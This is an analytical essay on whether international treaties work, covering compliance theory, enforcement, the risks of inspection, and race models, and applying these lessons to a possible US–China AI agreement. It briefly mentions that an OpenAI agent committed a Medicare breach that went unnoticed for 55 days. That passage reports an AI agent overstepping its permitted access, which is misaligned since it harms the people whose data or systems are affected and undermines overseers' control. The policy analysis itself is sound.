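*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states generally try to keep their treaties. Following a rule saves a government the effort of constantly recalculating its interests. The government helped write the rule, so it probably suits them, and officials feel some duty to obey. When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or changes outside its control. Their remedy is to clarify the wording, help the state and make everyone's conduct easier to see. They consider sanctions expensive, hard to organize and of doubtful use.

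Chayes and Chayes offer this as a working assumption because they think nobody can measure how often states comply in general. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan, and there is no obvious way to score that record.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that high compliance proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75% and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, the 1972 SALT agreement was shallow, because it froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, left room for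 the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%.

Their tariff model shows why deeper treaties need more punishment. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and as the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating (T in the restraint game) rises faster than the gain from cooperating (R). Suspending the deal for two periods after a country cheats is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

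Chayes and Chayes concede part of this in a footnote. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

The arms treaties of the Gorbachev years seem to contradict Downs and colleagues' argument that deep agreements need enforcement, since they were deep and set no penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system against which the treaties' depth is measured no longer exists. This works for the later treaties but not for the INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A better answer might be that each side could build missiles again if the other cheated, which is a penalty even if the treaty doesn't mention it.

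Both camps can find support in the nine cases. Russia told the other parties that it couldn't stop making CFCs on time, and conditional help solved the problem. Many governments failed to file declarations on biology until somebody trained their officials. But training would not have stopped Biopreparat, the agency that hid Soviet germ weapons work.

The cases differ in how much the offender gained. An AI company that reports an accident late because it wants to finish its investigation may only need a firm deadline and a number to call. A state that secretly trains a forbidden model expects a large advantage, so it must also fear losing something.

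### The review of 224 studies

A much broader test appeared in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as the co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

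*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the results for policymakers, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences afterward.

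Among treaties outside trade and finance, the researchers compared those with and without each of four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Treaties that few countries had negotiated also seemed to do better, and effects were larger around the time of signing than later. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may change behaviour. Another possibility is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

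This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to govern AI by trust, because most existing AI agreements offer transparency at best. But the review is weak evidence about security agreements. It covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the INF Treaty and the bargain between Argentina and Brazil. Security treaties are also meant to prevent rare events. If a treaty halved the yearly chance of a war from 2% to 1%, we would expect half a war in fifty years instead of one, and no statistical test could reliably detect the difference.

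The finding on enforcement also has problems, because governments don't add penalties at random, and those willing to accept them may already have been more likely to comply. The enforcement category may also be broad, since the review's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, grouped "naming and shaming" with fines and legal penalties.

Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. This also complicates the argument by Downs and colleagues that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted deeper cuts in trade barriers only because the WTO gained stronger powers to authorize retaliation.

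Trade agreements may have a built-in penalty. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that WTO members exchange concessions, whereas parties to a human rights treaty do not. A country that breaks a trade deal can therefore lose the concessions it received. A pause in AI development between two rivals would be similar, since either could resume development if the other did, but this penalty would help only if the injured side discovered the breach in time.

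### When openness is dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons when both would save money. They argue that inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or arming. If even the minimum inspection needed to deter cheating reveals too much, no agreement is possible.

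Sometimes states can check compliance by spying alone. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. But spies were better at counting ships than at estimating their weight. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000.

Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, and Britain refused to accept inspectors. Its navy feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

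Iraq shows how badly inspections can fail when they threaten a leader's safety. After the 1991 Gulf War, the same Iraqi office hid banned weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents, so full inspection could have got him killed. By 1996 Iraq had suspended the programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors at his palaces, and the US government took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

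Better-designed inspections can solve the problem. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most secret plants. It later proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest an outside monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, if both sides can trust it. The inspected state therefore still has to trust its inspectors, even if the other side no longer has to take its word that it is complying.

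*Dual Use Deception* (Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them very closely. If the technology is also used throughout a country's armed forces and economy, close inspection exposes many other secrets. AI has both problems, because one data centre can serve a bank, a hospital and an army. Gan's estimate of how long an AI pause could last omits the risk of exposing secrets, because it counts only the resources that monitoring uses.

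Openness can also increase risk by showing rivals how close a race is. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model developers who each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus s. The developer with the highest score wins, and its system avoids disaster with probability s.

Suppose two developers care only about winning safely, and each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows even its own capability, each does best by setting its safety level, s, to ½, so the risk is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the developer behind will cut its safety to zero to catch up. The leader can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, which averages one third.

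| What the two developers know or share | Average risk of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Neither knows any capability | 50% |
| Each knows only its own | 67% |
| Both know both | 67% |
| Both know both, and share a method that halves the slowdown from safety | 42% |

All the added risk in this example comes from each developer learning its own strength, which real developers largely know already. Publishing the rival's strength as well doesn't change the average risk, but it makes close races very dangerous and lopsided ones fairly safe. The risk is 90% when the known lead is 0.1 and 10% when it is 0.9.

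Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reach a similar view with a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Rivals cut safety when they discover that they are close, but may compete less hard when they discover that they are far apart, so publicity can raise or lower the overall risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

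Sharing a safety method has a different effect from revealing capabilities. In the last row of the table, the leader can achieve twice as much safety with the same lead, so the risk falls even though the race is just as close. But real safety methods can also improve capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues note that training models on human feedback, originally safety research, also made them perform better. Once two rivals have agreed to pause, each needs some information about the other's progress to know that the pause is real. It is therefore probably best to reveal capabilities to inspectors after an agreement, rather than to everyone during a race.

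### The same conditions in AI

Few of the people who could slow AI development clearly want to. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a legal speed limit, but President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction. American officials would rather start by keeping powerful models away from criminals and other nonstate actors, an aim that Beijing could share. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If he is right, the United States and China may find it easier to restrict everyone else's AI than their own, and other countries would have good reason to object.

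Detecting a breach would be hard even with good access. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for how fast the company's models were improving. OpenAI took 55 days to notice its own agent's Medicare breach. A government looking for secret research abroad would usually have less information than either.

American penalties for companies are small or nonexistent. Between states, the obvious penalty is to cut off advanced chips, but the United States already withholds its best chips from China. It can't threaten China with a restriction already in force, though it could offer to lift one in return for restraint.

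China is well behind in computing power, so a freeze would keep it behind, which is the same reason Brazil once had to refuse one. But an agreement might be harder to keep if China caught up. In Gan's main example, a trailing country with as much computing power as the leader would overtake a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

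Neither the American nor the Chinese government fully controls what its country's AI developers do. Under the American order, companies can choose whether to give the government early access to their models. Beijing has more power over Chinese companies, but those companies let anyone download most of their models, and no government can recall a model once people around the world have copied it.

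Time is probably the scarcest of these conditions, especially if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. The inspection body that American utilities founded needed nearly nine years to gain real influence over them. Washington and Beijing did agree on an incident channel within about four months of reviving their AI talks, so governments can move quickly on steps that require little of them. The UN Dialogue has only one more session authorized, in May 2027.

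### How these agreements fail

States have broken agreements for years before anyone could prove it, and proof doesn't guarantee a response. NIPP (2026), an American defence institute sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the process. This fits the case of Biopreparat, about which Britain and the United States stayed publicly silent in 1990. An AI agreement could say in advance what follows a confirmed breach, such as extra inspections within a week. That would give leaders an alternative to ignoring the breach or abandoning the agreement.

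A single objector has blocked reform of the Biological Weapons Convention, and the need for consensus has helped to keep the rules on military exercises unchanged since 2011. The WTO avoids this problem in trade disputes. The losing side could once block a ruling, but now a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The same change would fix the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which lets the United States or China block a surprise inspection. If cancelling an inspection required consensus, neither country could do it alone. Chayes and Chayes describe treaties that let a large majority change technical rules and let dissenters opt out. This arrangement might suit limits on chips or training methods, although it would be useless if a leading AI power opted out.

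Vague promises are easy to sign and seldom change much. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examined a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad. Four years after the code's adoption, most interviewees in four rich countries said it had brought no significant change in policy. Interviews eleven months after adoption had found much the same. Chayes and Chayes defend loose agreements because they can lead to more serious work. The Helsinki agreement supports their view, but the AI summit declarations have become weaker since 2024. The promise on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting could lead to more serious work or become weaker.

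People who choose what to disclose tend to leave out whatever hurts them. The Soviet Union filed declarations on biology that omitted its weapons. Anthropic's public risk report in August made AI's speedup of its research seem smaller than the private version did. According to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, governments' yearly reports on their readiness for epidemics are also open to manipulation, and few governments use the voluntary outside evaluations meant to correct them. METR's list of the evidence it could not discuss is a modest improvement, because readers can at least see where the gaps are.

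Governments and companies also change their minds. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 after six years of talks, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Making a treaty binding offers limited protection, since the United States left both the INF and Open Skies treaties. Permanent staff with regular work seem to help more. The agency that Argentina and Brazil created in 1991 has outlasted many changes of president, and the British and American AI safety institutes kept testing models after their governments took "safety" out of their names. The US–China incident channel has no announced staff yet, and Bessent and He Lifeng, the officials who have done most to arrange it, are also managing a trade dispute.
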